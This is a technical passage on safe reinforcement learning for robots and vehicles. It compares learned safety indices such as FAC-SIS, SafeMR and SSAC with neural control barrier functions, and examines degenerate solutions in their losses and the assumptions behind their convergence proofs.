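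FAC-SIS ended with values well below the handcrafted ones that Ma and colleagues used for comparison. The last two columns below give the distance at which φ = 0 for each index, using an illustrative limit of d_min = 0.3 m.

| Index | k | σ | n | Distance at rest | Distance closing at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.62 m | 1.18 m |
| Learned by FAC-SIS | 0.782 | 0.096 | 1.149 | 0.40 m | 1.11 m |
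| Fixed index used in SSAC | 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.36 m | 1.06 m |

The learned index mainly reduces the margin around a stationary robot, from 0.32 m to 0.10 m. At 1 m/s, it is almost as strict as the handcrafted index.

It is unclear which safety index this training run started from. Ma and colleagues say they began from the handcrafted index in one experiment, but in another they list a separate initial index with different measured performance and do not give its parameters.

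### Which way k moves in the braking example

At the 2 m state with k = 1, the policy brakes fully, so b = 2, and the multiplier is at its maximum, λ_max. The excess is g = 0.3 − 0.005b − 0.1kb, and its derivative with respect to k is −0.1b = −0.2. The index gradient is therefore −0.2·λ_max, so gradient descent raises k. Once k reaches 1.45, the excess under full braking, 0.29 − 0.2k, falls to zero and the state has a safe action.

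At the published settings, each index update changes k by at most 0.000008, so raising k from 1 to 1.45 takes at least 56,000 index updates, or about 1.35 million gradient steps.

If J were the loss, k would stop increasing at 1.45. The actual update goes past this value because the multiplier there is still about 6.7, which gives a gradient of −1.3. At this state, a larger k always reduces the braking needed to hold the energy level, so k keeps rising. The calculation ignores a drawback at other states, where a larger k forces the vehicle to start slowing down farther from the obstacle.

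A state just outside the boundary pushes k in the opposite direction. With k still at 1, a vehicle 4.05 m away and closing at 3 m/s has φ = −0.05 and counts as low-energy. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, it is 3.76 m away and closing at 2.8 m/s. φ has risen above zero to 0.04, so the excess is 0.04.

Because the old energy was negative, only the new energy enters the excess, and its derivative with respect to k is the new closing speed, 2.8. The index gradient is therefore +2.8·λ_max, fourteen times as strong as the one at 2 m, so gradient descent lowers k. Reducing k to 0.986 removes this breach by relabelling the next state as low-energy. Raising k would be the better repair, but gradient descent does not get there on its own, because the excess at this state first grows to 0.087, at k ≈ 1.02, before it falls to zero at k = 1.45.

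Whether k rises or falls therefore depends on which states are sampled. If the sampled vehicles all close at 3 m/s, at distances spread evenly between 1 m and 4.09 m, the high-energy states outweigh those in the narrow band at the boundary and k rises. A single vehicle that coasts to 4.05 m and then brakes fully produces one breach at the boundary and four above it before it slows enough for φ to stop rising. These five breaches add 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0 to the gradient of J, before multiplying by λ_max, so k falls. Ma and colleagues report that both k and σ fell steadily in the Safety Gym runs.

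The sample also determines which safety indexes count as valid. If no sampled vehicle exceeds 2 m/s, a k of 0.95 is enough for the high-energy states, but if speed were unlimited, no finite k would be enough. For the same reason, a barrier that is linear in position and velocity is valid for a point mass with bounded acceleration only if it forbids all movement towards the limit, as Serlin and colleagues (2023) show in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*. Ma and colleagues suggest that their learned index is less cautious than one derived from a design rule because training makes it feasible only in the region the agent has sampled.

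### Zero loss at σ = −10

J can also be low because the index labels dangerous states as safe. Ma and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, so the following analysis of their loss is not a published finding.

If k stays at 1 and σ is set to −10 in the braking example, a vehicle touching the obstacle at 3 m/s has φ = −10 + 1 − 0 + 3 = −6. Every state the vehicle can reach is low-energy and stays low-energy whatever the driver does, so every action satisfies the decrease condition and J is zero. The index is therefore a valid certificate by the definition in the joint-synthesis paper. But the original braking state has φ = −8 and φ0 = −1, so it lies in the set that is forward invariant according to the lemma, and the vehicle leaves that set within half a second.

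Indices in this family need σ ≥ 0 to be safety certificates, but J does not include this condition. At d = d_min, φ equals σ plus k times the closing speed, so φ ≤ 0 allows the vehicle to reach the limit at any closing speed up to −σ/k, which is 10 m/s when σ = −10 and k = 1. If σ ≥ 0 and k > 0, φ ≤ 0 allows no closing speed at the limit, and the lemma's conclusion holds up to the error of the time step.

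Minimizing J also never raises σ. At a high-energy state, σ contributes equally to the energy before and after the step and cancels out, so the derivative of J with respect to σ is 0. At a low-energy state, only the next energy counts, so the derivative is 1. For any fixed set of transitions, lowering σ therefore either reduces J or leaves it unchanged, and a sufficiently negative σ always brings J to zero. The appendix to the joint-synthesis paper gives the same two derivatives and uses them to explain why σ fell during training. The authors present this as a reasonable trend and do not consider what would happen if σ kept falling.

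Several things could have kept σ positive in their experiments:

- **The range of the parameters.** The index comes from Zhao and colleagues, who define σ, n, k and η as positive numbers. An implementation that enforces this for σ rules out σ = −10. The published FAC-SIS update is a plain clipped gradient step, with no operation that returns σ to the positive range.
- **The starting point and the step size.** If σ started at the handcrafted 0.3, it covered about two thirds of the way to zero. At the final learning rate, the remaining 0.096 would take at least another 96,000 index updates, or 2.3 million gradient steps. A longer run or a higher rate might have crossed zero.
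- **A loss that reaches zero first.** If k, σ and n arrive at values for which the policy satisfies the condition throughout the sample, the gradient of J vanishes and σ stops wherever it happens to be.

The last of these is the most reassuring, but it may not take effect. In the braking example with k fixed at 1, lowering σ only moves the boundary closer to the obstacle. A vehicle coasting at 3 m/s still crosses it, now at a distance of 4 + σ. The breaches end only near σ = −4, where that distance falls to zero. Increasing k by 0.45 would solve the problem, but the sample may lower k instead.

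Restraining σ also depends on an accurate multiplier network. At a low-energy state where the constraint holds with slack, λ(s) should be zero, which turns off the index update. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network that raises the penalty at a hazard can also raise it at safe states nearby. Any such error at a low-energy state lowers σ, even though the policy has not violated a constraint there, and no error at other states raises it again. Ma and colleagues had already identified oscillation and sensitivity to the multiplier update as weaknesses of feasible actor-critic, on which FAC-SIS builds.

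The exponent n is harder to analyse, partly because the paper's derivative for it is wrong. The appendix gives the derivative of d_min^n − d^n with respect to n as n(d_min^(n−1) − d^(n−1)), which treats the distance as the variable. The correct derivative is d_min^n ln d_min − d^n ln d. For d_min = 0.3, d = 0.5 and n = 2, the paper's formula gives −0.4, which would raise n, while the correct one gives +0.065, which would lower it. A fall in n from 2 to 1.149 is therefore less surprising than the appendix suggests.

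Requiring positive parameters does not rule out every degenerate solution. As σ, k and n all approach zero, φ becomes nearly flat, and all its violations become small without disappearing. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) describes the same effect in neural network barrier functions, whose values can shrink towards zero during training while still breaking the constraints. The paper divides the function by its average value over a set of known safe states, so that scaling the function down uniformly does not lower the loss. FAC-SIS is partly protected because the coefficient of d^n is fixed at 1. Its learned parameters are far from the values that flatten φ, though all three are lower than the handcrafted ones.

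### Ruling out the degenerate index

Researchers who train barrier functions as neural networks usually add a term for states that they know to be unsafe. In the notation of So and colleagues, where B is positive in danger like φ, the term is

max{ ε − B(x), 0 }

averaged over unsafe states x, with ε a small positive constant. It is zero only if B is at least ε at all of them, so an index with σ = −10 would incur a large loss. The term does not carry over to FAC-SIS unchanged, because a sound index can be negative inside the limit, as it is for a vehicle that is too close but retreating, and the term would penalise it for that. Replacing φ with max{φ, φ0} would avoid this difficulty. With σ = −10 the combined function is simply φ0, whose violations in the braking example J does detect.

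So and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which adding a positive constant to a barrier function can leave both loss terms at zero while the set of low-energy states becomes empty. The corresponding index here, with k = 1.5 and σ = 10, satisfies the decrease condition with η = 0 but requires 15.5 m of distance at 3 m/s. Many methods add a third loss term that requires negative values on a set of safe states. This set is difficult to choose because no valid barrier exists if it is too large, and the barrier may be needlessly cautious if it is too small.

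Another remedy is to build the requirement into the function. Liu, Liu and Dolan (2022), in *Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*, replace the safety specification ρ, which plays the part of φ0, with

ρ*(x) = ( nn(x) − nn(x_e) )² + ρ(x)

where nn is a neural network and x_e is a state that the user knows to be safe. The square cannot be negative, so training can shrink the allowed region but never enlarge it, and because the square is zero at x_e, the region cannot become empty. The equivalent for FAC-SIS would be to write σ as the square of a trainable number. Unlike FAC-SIS, their method needs a fully known model of the system.

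Two papers from late 2026 also handle the unsafe set explicitly. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) defines the deployed barrier piecewise, so that its value is at least 1 at every state outside the safe set, whatever the network outputs. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains a certificate and a policy jointly, as FAC-SIS does, but for monotone systems, whose dynamics preserve an ordering of the states. If the total loss is exactly zero, the learned policy provably keeps the system out of a specified unsafe set. Zero loss can therefore imply safety under joint training, but it does not for J, because nothing in J refers to the unsafe states.

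### SafeMR: keeping the index from growing too high

J also does not distinguish a valid index that lets the robot work from one that makes it stand still. *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vehicle on a narrow road with danger on both sides. If the index assigns high energy too far from each side, the vehicle cannot pass, even though passing would be safe. The paper's algorithm, SafeMR, keeps the multiplier network and three-speed training of FAC-SIS and adds a penalty on indices that are higher than necessary.

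Zheng and colleagues explain that there is no gradient for choosing the safety index φ to maximize reward. The index appears only in the constraint term of the Lagrangian. The reward term, −v^π(s), contains the policy but not φ, so its derivative with respect to k, σ or n is zero.

Reward still has an indirect influence through the multipliers. At the 2 m state with k = 2, the multiplier of 4.9 is the reward lost per unit of constraint. Multiplying it by the derivative of g gives −0.71, the rate at which the required braking falls as k increases. This product covers only the current step at the sampled state, so it leaves out the reward the vehicle loses because a larger k makes it slow down earlier.

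SafeMR therefore uses the size of the index as a substitute for lost reward. Its index places σ inside the power,

φ = (σ + d_min)^n − d^n − k·ḋ

and it adds this term to the loss, where a and b are now fixed positive weights:

a(σ + d_min)^n + bk

The term consists of the parts of φ that raise energy when the robot approaches an obstacle. In the braking example with b = 0.15, it pushes k down, which J does not. Suppose the sample contains only the 2 m state and the rest of the loss is J multiplied by a cap of 100. Below k = 1.45, the upward push of 0.2 × 100 = 20 exceeds the downward pull of 0.15. Above 1.45, only the downward pull remains, so a k that starts at 3 falls to 1.45, and the distance required at 3 m/s falls from 10 m to 5.35 m.

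The result is worse if infeasible states are rare. When fewer than 0.75% of sampled states resemble this one, the average upward push is below 0.15 and k settles at an invalid value. So and colleagues raise a similar objection to terms that enlarge the safe set of a neural barrier function. Such a term is nonzero even for the best possible barrier, so its weight trades the size of the safe set against how well the barrier meets the safety conditions.

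The added term makes the drift in σ worse. It lowers σ as long as σ + d_min is positive, and the decrease condition still never raises it. Zheng and colleagues explicitly say that σ, k and n should all be positive, but their printed update has no step that enforces this either.

They report the learned parameters for three choices of the weights in one Safety Gym task, with obstacles of size 0.15:

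| a | b | k | σ | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.835 | 0.201 | 2.084 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.753 | 0.185 | 2.194 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.882 | 0.223 | 1.984 |

The penalty term does not act on each parameter as intended. When a was raised, σ fell but n rose. Zheng and colleagues assume that a larger n always means higher energy, but (σ + d_min)^n grows with n only if σ + d_min is greater than 1. With obstacles this small, σ + d_min is probably below 1, and if so, the penalty favours a larger n. When b, the weight on k, was raised, k rose instead of falling. There is only one set of values for each setting, so this could be due to an interaction between the parameters or variation between training runs.

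SafeMR earned higher returns than FAC-SIS in the authors' experiments, but they state that the convergence analysis for FAC-SIS does not apply to SafeMR. The added term still contributes a gradient after constraint violations stop, so the index may not settle at a minimum of the original loss. They expect training to converge in practice because the violation term quickly falls to zero and the added term stays bounded as long as the parameters do.

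## Neural barrier functions learned from the policy's own data

FAC-SIS and SafeMR adjust three parameters, so their indices can take only the shapes that the formula allows. In the braking example, no choice of k, σ and n exactly reproduces the true stopping boundary, d = 1 + v²/4. A neural network could approximate it closely, and could also use lidar readings directly as input. But a newly initialised network, unlike the formula, has no built-in information about collisions, so it must learn from the data which states are dangerous.

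### Three losses in place of a formula

In *Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning through Neural Barrier Certificate*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) train a network B(x) on transitions that the policy collects, without a model of the dynamics. They minimise the network's violations of the properties that define a barrier. The tutorial *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two such properties for discrete time. B must be positive at every state that violates the specification, using the same sign convention as φ, where positive values mean danger. Every state must also have an action that keeps the change in B within a permitted rate, which means B(x′) ≤ (1 − c)B(x) when that rate is proportional to B.

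Researchers commonly turn these requirements into three losses, each averaged over its own set of data:

- on states labelled safe, max{ ε + B(x), 0 }
- on states labelled unsafe, max{ ε − B(x), 0 }
- on recorded transitions, max{ B(x′) − (1 − c)B(x), 0 }

The first two losses are classification losses, which push B below −ε at safe states and above ε at unsafe ones. The third is the invariance loss.

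The labels rule out constant certificates. A network that outputs −1 at every state, the neural counterpart of the index with σ = −10, has no invariance loss but has a loss of 1 + ε at each unsafe state. A network that outputs +1 everywhere has the same loss at each safe state. Without the margin ε, a network that outputs zero everywhere would make all three losses zero.

A barrier needs only *some* action that satisfies its condition, but the invariance loss is computed on the action the policy took. If the policy coasts where it should brake, the loss is positive even though braking would satisfy the condition. B therefore comes to describe the states that the current policy can keep safe, and its safe region can grow only as the policy improves.

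### Several steps at once

Applying the one-step condition n times gives

B(x_{t+n}) ≤ (1 − c)ⁿ B(x_t)

Yang and colleagues extend the invariance loss over several steps to balance bias against variance. The trade-off resembles the one between one-step and multi-step value estimates in ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the earlier example, the vehicle is 2 m from the obstacle and closing at 3 m/s, and under full braking it crosses the 1 m limit at the fourth step. If B is 0.1 there, the one-step condition requires at least 0.111 one step earlier, then 0.123, 0.137 and finally 0.152 at the starting state. The starting value therefore depends on three intermediate outputs of the network, and an error in any of them distorts the next, which is the bias. The four-step condition links the starting state directly to the crossing and gives 0.1/0.9⁴ = 0.152 without the intermediate outputs.

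However, the outcome over many steps depends on every action in between. From 4 m, a stochastic policy may brake in one episode and crash in the next, so training on one recording raises B at that state and training on the other lowers it. The loss varies more between recordings as the span gets longer.

The condition over a long span can also hold when the system leaves the low-energy set partway through. If B goes from −1 to 0.5 and then to −0.9, the two-step condition holds because −0.9 is below −0.81, even though the system left the set at the middle step. A sound loss must therefore also include short spans.

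### From certificate to policy

SSAC improves its policy with the gradient of a critic that predicts the excess. Yang and colleagues instead put an importance sampling weight into the multi-step constraint, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If braking had a probability of 0.2 under the old policy and has 0.3 under the new one, the recorded outcome counts 1.5 times as much. Training can then lower the weighted violation by making actions with bad outcomes less likely, without a model or a derivative of B with respect to the action.

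Two later papers by the group, *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) and *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026), class the method with those that turn a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones, mostly through Lagrange multipliers. Neither description mentions a multiplier network, and the barrier paper's abstract doesn't either. Its results are therefore evidence for neural certificates but shouldn't count as evidence for state-dependent multipliers.

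Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested the method on classic control problems, robot tasks in Safety Gym and driving tasks in the simulator MetaDrive. They report near-zero violations, with high rewards compared to the baselines, and found that the learned barriers identified the feasible regions on several tasks.

Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) is a neural method closer to FAC-SIS, and it does use a multiplier network. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) explains that RCRL learns the largest value of the specification along the policy's future path and constrains that value to be at most zero.

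Ganai and colleagues argue that the maximum violation is a weak training signal. If a path contains violations of 0.5 and then 0.3, removing the second leaves the maximum at 0.5, so the policy is not rewarded for the improvement. They instead estimate the probability of any future violation, and use the discounted sum of costs to reduce both the size and the number of violations.

### The cost of unsafe labels

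A hand-designed index assigns high energy to a collision even if the robot has never had one, but a neural barrier usually needs examples of unsafe states. When the state is just a position and a speed, a programmer can make up unsafe states and label them with φ0. Realistic lidar readings from inside a collision are harder to invent, and a made-up state lacks the transitions that led to it. One alternative is to search for unsafe states in a learned dynamics model, as *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) does. A model-free agent has no such model, so it has to enter unsafe states to collect examples.

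As with 0/1 collision costs, a policy that gets safer then produces less of the data that its certificate needs. Yang, Teh and colleagues call this the safety paradox. They analyse a function that also appears in the group's barrier work, the constraint decay function

F(x) = E[ γ^N ]

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. F is 1 at a violation, falls as the violation recedes, and is 0 if none ever comes. Let μ and σ_N be the mean and standard deviation of N from some state. If the agent estimates F by averaging K trajectories from there, the expected relative error is at most

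|ln γ| σ_N / √K + (ln γ)² σ_N² / γ^μ

Under further assumptions, a safer policy has a larger σ_N at infeasible states far from a violation, which raises the bound. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the bound is 0.8% for a state with μ = 20 and σ_N = 5, and about 194% for a state with μ = 200 and σ_N = 50.

The error does not necessarily rise when its upper limit does. This limit is loose because its second term does not shrink with more data, whereas the real error of an average does. If N were roughly normally distributed, the typical errors in the two cases would be about 0.5% and 5%, which is still a tenfold increase, though much less extreme than the bound.

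As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose training a second policy to cause violations. This policy collects half of the data whenever more than 95% of recent states are feasible. Importance weights correct for the difference between the two policies, and a limit on how far the policies may diverge keeps the weights usable. On Safety-Gymnasium, the finished policy had fewer violations than those trained with the other methods they compared. This approach is expensive on a physical robot, though, because the algorithm deliberately causes more crashes when training has been safe.

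### Better labels through feasible region iteration

Labels can also be wrong. Labelling every state with φ0 ≤ 0 as safe, for example, would include the vehicle at 2 m, which no action can save. Expert demonstrations avoid some of these errors but cover only the states the expert visited. In *Synthesizing Control Barrier Functions With Feasible Region Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that such inaccurate labels keep barriers from certifying the largest possible region. Their algorithm first learns which states are feasible, then uses the result to label data for the barrier.

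It learns this with the constraint decay function. Let c(x) now be 1 at a violation and 0 elsewhere. In a deterministic system,

F(x) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ F(x′)

which allows the agent to learn F from single transitions, much as it learns a value function. The algorithm alternates between finding the feasible region of the current policy and changing the policy to enlarge that region.

Suppose the first policy always coasts. Starting from 4 m at 3 m/s, the vehicle breaks the limit at the eleventh step. With γ = 0.99, this gives F = 0.895, and the state counts as infeasible. Once the policy has learned to brake, the vehicle stops at 1.75 m and F drops to zero. From 2 m at the same speed, even the best policy breaks the limit at the fourth step, so F stays at 0.961 and the state is still correctly labeled unsafe.

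In practice, a network never outputs exactly zero everywhere it should, so Yang, Teh and colleagues' 2026 algorithm treats a state as feasible when the learned value is at most 0.1. With γ = 0.99, this means no violation for about 230 steps.

In the reported experiments, feasible region iteration again had near-zero violations, with rewards comparable to or above those of the baselines. The group's 2026 paper puts the policy update in the same broad class as that of the 2023 barrier method. In *Feasible Policy Iteration*, Yang and colleagues move away from multipliers because Lagrangian training gives no guarantees about intermediate policies. Their method maximises reward inside the current feasible region and minimises the feasibility function outside it. It had strictly zero violations on low-dimensional tasks and fewer violations than earlier methods on larger ones.

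### Judging an action without predicting the next state

All the barriers so far take only a state as input, so checking a proposed action means predicting the state it leads to. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, put the action into the barrier. A state-action control barrier function Q^B(x, u), where u is the action, comes with a safe set that meets three conditions:

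- every state in the set satisfies the specification
- every state in the set has an action with Q^B(x, u) ≤ 0
- every action with Q^B(x, u) ≤ 0 leads to another state in the set

To satisfy the certificate, the controller searches at each step for the action with the lowest task cost among those with Q^B ≤ 0. This method needs no Lagrange multiplier, and its safety part can be reused when the task changes.

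SSAC's safety critic is very similar. If the index is valid and the critic is exact, any action with a predicted excess of at most zero keeps a low-energy state at low energy, as the third condition requires. Ma and colleagues use the critic only in training, whereas He and colleagues would consult it before every action.

When no expert controller is available, He and colleagues learn Q^B by reinforcement learning from the equation

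Q^B(x, u) = max{ φ0(x), min over u′ of Q^B(x′, u′) }

The smallest solution is the worst value of φ0 that the system cannot avoid after action u, even if it acts as safely as possible from then on. In the braking example, a vehicle at 3.7 m and 3 m/s may coast for another step. At 3.4 m, coasting gives a value of +0.15 and full braking gives −0.15, so the controller has to brake hard. The hand-designed index with k = 1.5 would have started slowing the vehicle at 5.5 m.

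Training needs no separate unsafe labels, because φ0 appears in the equation and Q^B can never be lower than φ0. The network can still overestimate the danger, because any constant above the highest value of φ0 also solves the equation and marks every action as dangerous. He and colleagues therefore add ρ times Q^B to the squared error to push the network towards the smallest solution, which has the largest safe set.

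With the loss as written, and with the training target held fixed during each update, as is usual, this term also puts the best fit ρ/2 below the target. The shortfall accumulates over the steps before a danger. For example, a vehicle 2 m from an obstacle and moving at 3 m/s hits it after ten steps even under full braking, and φ0 is 1 at the collision. With ρ = 0.2, eleven shortfalls of 0.1 lower this value to −0.1 at the starting state, so a state that leads to an unavoidable collision counts as safe. A much smaller ρ avoids the error in this example but gives less protection against solutions that are too high.

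He and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning route has no formal guarantee, since the learning error could be arbitrarily large. They do derive guarantees for learning from a safe expert, provided the error stays within a known bound. In vehicle simulations, their framework kept to the constraints and completed tasks better than model-based methods and reward shaping did. An earlier model-based version, in *State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), was designed instead to let safety filters run with little computation.

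### BarrierFormer

*BarrierFormer* (Chauhan and Garg, September 2026) trains a barrier network, called the barrier critic, together with a policy for robots that see only nearby obstacles. A transformer takes in the last 12 observations and the actions between them. Its outputs include a correction to a simple controller that heads for the goal and a prediction of how the robot's state will change, which the model uses to simulate the next six steps. The barrier critic scores each simulated observation, and training penalises a smooth version of the worst breach of the one-step condition over those steps.

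Chauhan and Garg justify the longer horizon by arguing that a controller can obey the one-step condition and still reach a state with no admissible action. By their own definition, this can happen only with an invalid barrier, because every state in a valid barrier's safe set has an admissible action and every admissible action keeps the system in the set. A half-trained network will often be invalid, so the horizon is better understood as protection against errors in the certificate.

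Their labelling rule marks a collision as unsafe and a state followed by 32 steps without a collision as safe. A state shortly before a crash gets no label, since a better policy might have avoided the crash. In the braking example, 32 steps of 0.1 seconds are enough to keep inevitably unsafe states from being labelled safe. A vehicle at 3 m/s can stop in 15 steps, so any such state leads to a violation well before the 32 steps are up. A heavier or faster vehicle might need a longer horizon. A separate buffer keeps episodes with collisions, so the supply of unsafe examples does not run out as the policy improves.

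The policy learns to satisfy the barrier condition in two ways. First, during training, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the simple controller that satisfies the condition over the six steps, and the policy learns to imitate the first action of the result. Second, the penalty on imagined breaches sends gradients through the barrier critic into the policy. This penalty has a fixed weight, so there is no multiplier to adapt. The penalty also trains the barrier, so training could lower the penalty by changing the barrier to permit unsafe behaviour, as can happen with the index in FAC-SIS, but here the labels limit how much the barrier can change in this way.

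The table gives the percentage of test episodes without a collision, followed by the percentage that both avoided a collision and reached the goal. The double integrator is a point mass controlled by acceleration, and the Dubins car is a simple model of a vehicle that must steer to change direction. Model predictive control (MPC) plans with the true dynamics. ConBaT is a transformer that corrects actions with a learned barrier, while CBF-RL and CoBL-Diffusion use predefined barriers.

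| Method | Double integrator | Dubins car | Crazyflie drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BarrierFormer | 100 / 97.9 | 97.9 / 93.8 | 94.8 / 89.6 |
| MPC | 99.0 / 95.8 | 97.9 / 94.8 | 93.8 / 93.8 |
| ConBaT | 72.9 / 68.8 | 64.6 / 21.9 | 91.7 / 88.5 |
| CBF-RL | 67.7 / 67.7 | 56.3 / 52.1 | 88.5 / 85.4 |
| CoBL-Diffusion | 76.0 / 21.9 | 70.8 / 2.1 | 99.0 / 0 |

BarrierFormer roughly matches MPC on safety and takes about 5 microseconds per step instead of 3 to 9 milliseconds. Its rates correspond to zero, two and five collisions in 96 episodes on the three systems, and five in 96 is not near zero. Chauhan and Garg reimplemented all the baselines, including two that their developers had tested only on simpler dynamics, so the large gaps to those two methods may partly result from applying them to more complex dynamics. Safety generally fell as they added obstacles to the workspace. The trained policy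 runs without a model, but the optimiser that teaches it queries the simulator, so the training is not model-free in the sense that FAC-SIS is.

### Formula or network

A network's extra expressiveness matters most where the formula excludes states that are actually safe, as the index with k = 1.5 does in the braking example. According to *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, barrier functions and safety indices may never recover the largest feasible region, while functions learned from a policy's future violations can do so in theory. In practice, a network that can represent the right boundary may not learn it, and because of these errors the region it marks as safe may not be forward invariant.

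A formula is far easier to read than a neural network. If FAC-SIS had driven σ to −10, anyone looking at the three parameters could have seen the problem. In a network, the same fault can occur in only a small part of the state space, where it is easy to miss. A researcher can plot B to look for it when the system has two state variables, but for a robot with dozens of lidar inputs, a plot shows only a slice of the state space.

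For some systems, a designer can prove a rule for k once and then verify each new index with a short calculation. For a neural barrier, a low loss is evidence only about the sampled states, and a claim about other states needs a separate verification step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) builds that step into the training loop.

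Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, combine the two approaches by training a network to estimate only the difference between a conservative handcrafted barrier and a less cautious one. A model predictive controller keeps the system safe during training. The resulting controllers were less conservative on a second-order integrator and a ball balanced on a beam. The handcrafted part stays readable, but its safety proof does not extend to the combined barrier, so any region the network adds to the safe set needs a separate check.

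## What the proofs establish and what they assume

Three claims about these methods are easy to confuse. The first is that a valid certificate makes it possible to keep the system safe, and its proof is short. The second is that training converges, for which Ma and colleagues give a long proof under assumptions that their experiments only partly meet. The third, which FAC-SIS also depends on, is that the index found by training is valid. Ma and colleagues state this in the abstract of the joint-synthesis paper, but their theorem does not imply it.

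### From a valid certificate to a safe system

Suppose the system starts with φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 and takes an action from the safe action set at every step. Such an action always exists because the certificate is valid. When φ(s) ≤ 0, the term max{φ(s) − η, 0} is zero, so the decrease condition gives φ(s′) < 0. By induction, φ stays below zero from then on.

It remains to show that φ0 also stays at or below zero. Zhao and colleagues prove this for the collision index by looking at a robot exactly at the limit. When d = d_min, the two distance terms in φ cancel, and φ ≤ 0 becomes

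σ − kḋ ≤ 0, or ḋ ≥ σ/k

With positive σ and k, a robot at the limit d = d_min must be moving away from the obstacle. In continuous time, a robot that starts outside the limit would have to be approaching the obstacle at d_min to cross it, so it never crosses. This step requires σ to be positive, so the proof does not cover an index like the one with σ = −10.

SSAC sets η to zero, so a system that starts at high energy may not return to low energy. In the SSAC paper, Ma and colleagues nevertheless cite a proof that it would.

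A trained policy satisfies the decrease condition only approximately. If it misses by at most ε at each step, then

φ(s′) ≤ max{ φ(s) − η, 0 } + ε

If η is at least ε, the energy of a system that starts at low energy never rises above ε. If σ is also at least ε, the argument at the limit still works, because ḋ ≥ (σ − ε)/k ≥ 0. If η = 0, the errors can add up. With SSAC's σ of 0.04, an error of 0.001 per step could use up the margin in 40 steps of a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode.

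### Extra derivatives and finite time steps

Some constraints need a second derivative in the index, for example when the controller sets how fast the braking changes rather than the braking itself. One such index is φ = φ0 + 2φ̇0 + φ̈0. Its polynomial, 1 + 2x + x², has a double root at −1, so it meets the requirement of real, negative roots. A vehicle 0.1 m short of the limit, closing at 1 m/s and braking at 1.9 m/s², has φ = −0.1 + 2 − 1.9 = 0. If the controller then holds φ at zero, the vehicle still crosses the limit after 0.11 seconds and goes about 0.3 m past it.

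The missing condition is that φ0 + φ̇0 must also start at or below zero, and here it starts at 0.9. Zhao and colleagues, citing Liu and Tomizuka, state the general invariance result without this condition. According to *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a linear index requires a set of inequalities, and there is no general result for nonlinear indices with more than one derivative. The SSAC and FAC-SIS experiments use only one derivative, so the problem does not affect them.

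Finite time steps affect the proofs because a robot that checks its energy every 0.1 seconds can be outside the limit at one check and inside it at the next, without being exactly at the limit at either. Zhao and colleagues deal with this by setting n = 1 and making σ larger than the greatest distance the robot can close in one step, which is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 m in the braking example. Any robot close enough to reach the limit within a step then has d − d_min < σ, and φ ≤ 0 requires it to be moving away already. Their proof also assumes that acceleration is constant within each step and that at most one obstacle is critical at a time.

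### How the convergence proofs work

Let θ be the weights of the policy network, ξ the weights of the multiplier network and ζ the parameters of the index. Each update moves one of these a small distance along a noisy gradient. The theory of stochastic approximation treats the sequence of updates as a noisy simulation of a differential equation, which for the policy is

θ̇ = −∇_θ L′(θ, ξ, ζ)

The step sizes β must have an infinite sum, so that the weights can move as far as necessary, and a finite sum of squares, so that the noise averages out. The ratios β_ξ/β_θ and β_ζ/β_ξ must also go to zero, so that the multipliers and the index barely change while the policy settles. For example, after k updates the step sizes could be k^−0.6 for the policy (β_θ), k^−0.8 for the multipliers (β_ξ) and k^−1 for the index (β_ζ).

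For each timescale, Ma and colleagues construct a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system comes to rest. For the policy it is the gap between L′ and its local minimum at θ*:

V(θ) = L′(θ, ξ, ζ) − L′(θ*, ξ, ζ), with V̇ = −‖∇_θ L′‖²

The gap shrinks until the gradient is zero. For the multipliers the argument uses the gap to a local maximum, with the policy close to its best response. If the policy is still off by ε_θ, the bound becomes

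V̇ ≤ −‖∇_ξ L′‖² + K‖ε_θ‖·‖∇_ξ L′‖

for some constant K. This is negative as long as the gradient is larger than K‖ε_θ‖, and ε_θ shrinks because the policy learns faster. (Both papers print the multiplier's differential equation as descent, although the algorithms use ascent. Reversing the signs repairs the argument.) The same reasoning then applies to the index.

The limit is a local saddle point. For all nearby θ and ξ,

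L′(θ*, ξ, ζ*) ≤ L′(θ*, ξ*, ζ*) ≤ L′(θ, ξ*, ζ*)

so neither the policy nor the multipliers can improve by a small change. For SSAC, where the index is fixed, this is the whole result. For FAC-SIS, ζ* is also a local minimum over the index parameters.

| Assumption | Its use in the proof | In the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic dynamics | An action has only one possible excess | SSAC's driving task had randomly generated traffic |
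| Compact state and action sets | Bounds the noise in the gradients | Reasonable, given physical limits |
| Smooth networks | Stops gradients from changing abruptly | Networks used a smooth activation function |
| Accurate critics | Gives the policy the right gradient | Critics learned alongside the policy |
| Decaying, separated step sizes | Lets each variable settle before a slower one moves | Learning rates ended at positive values |
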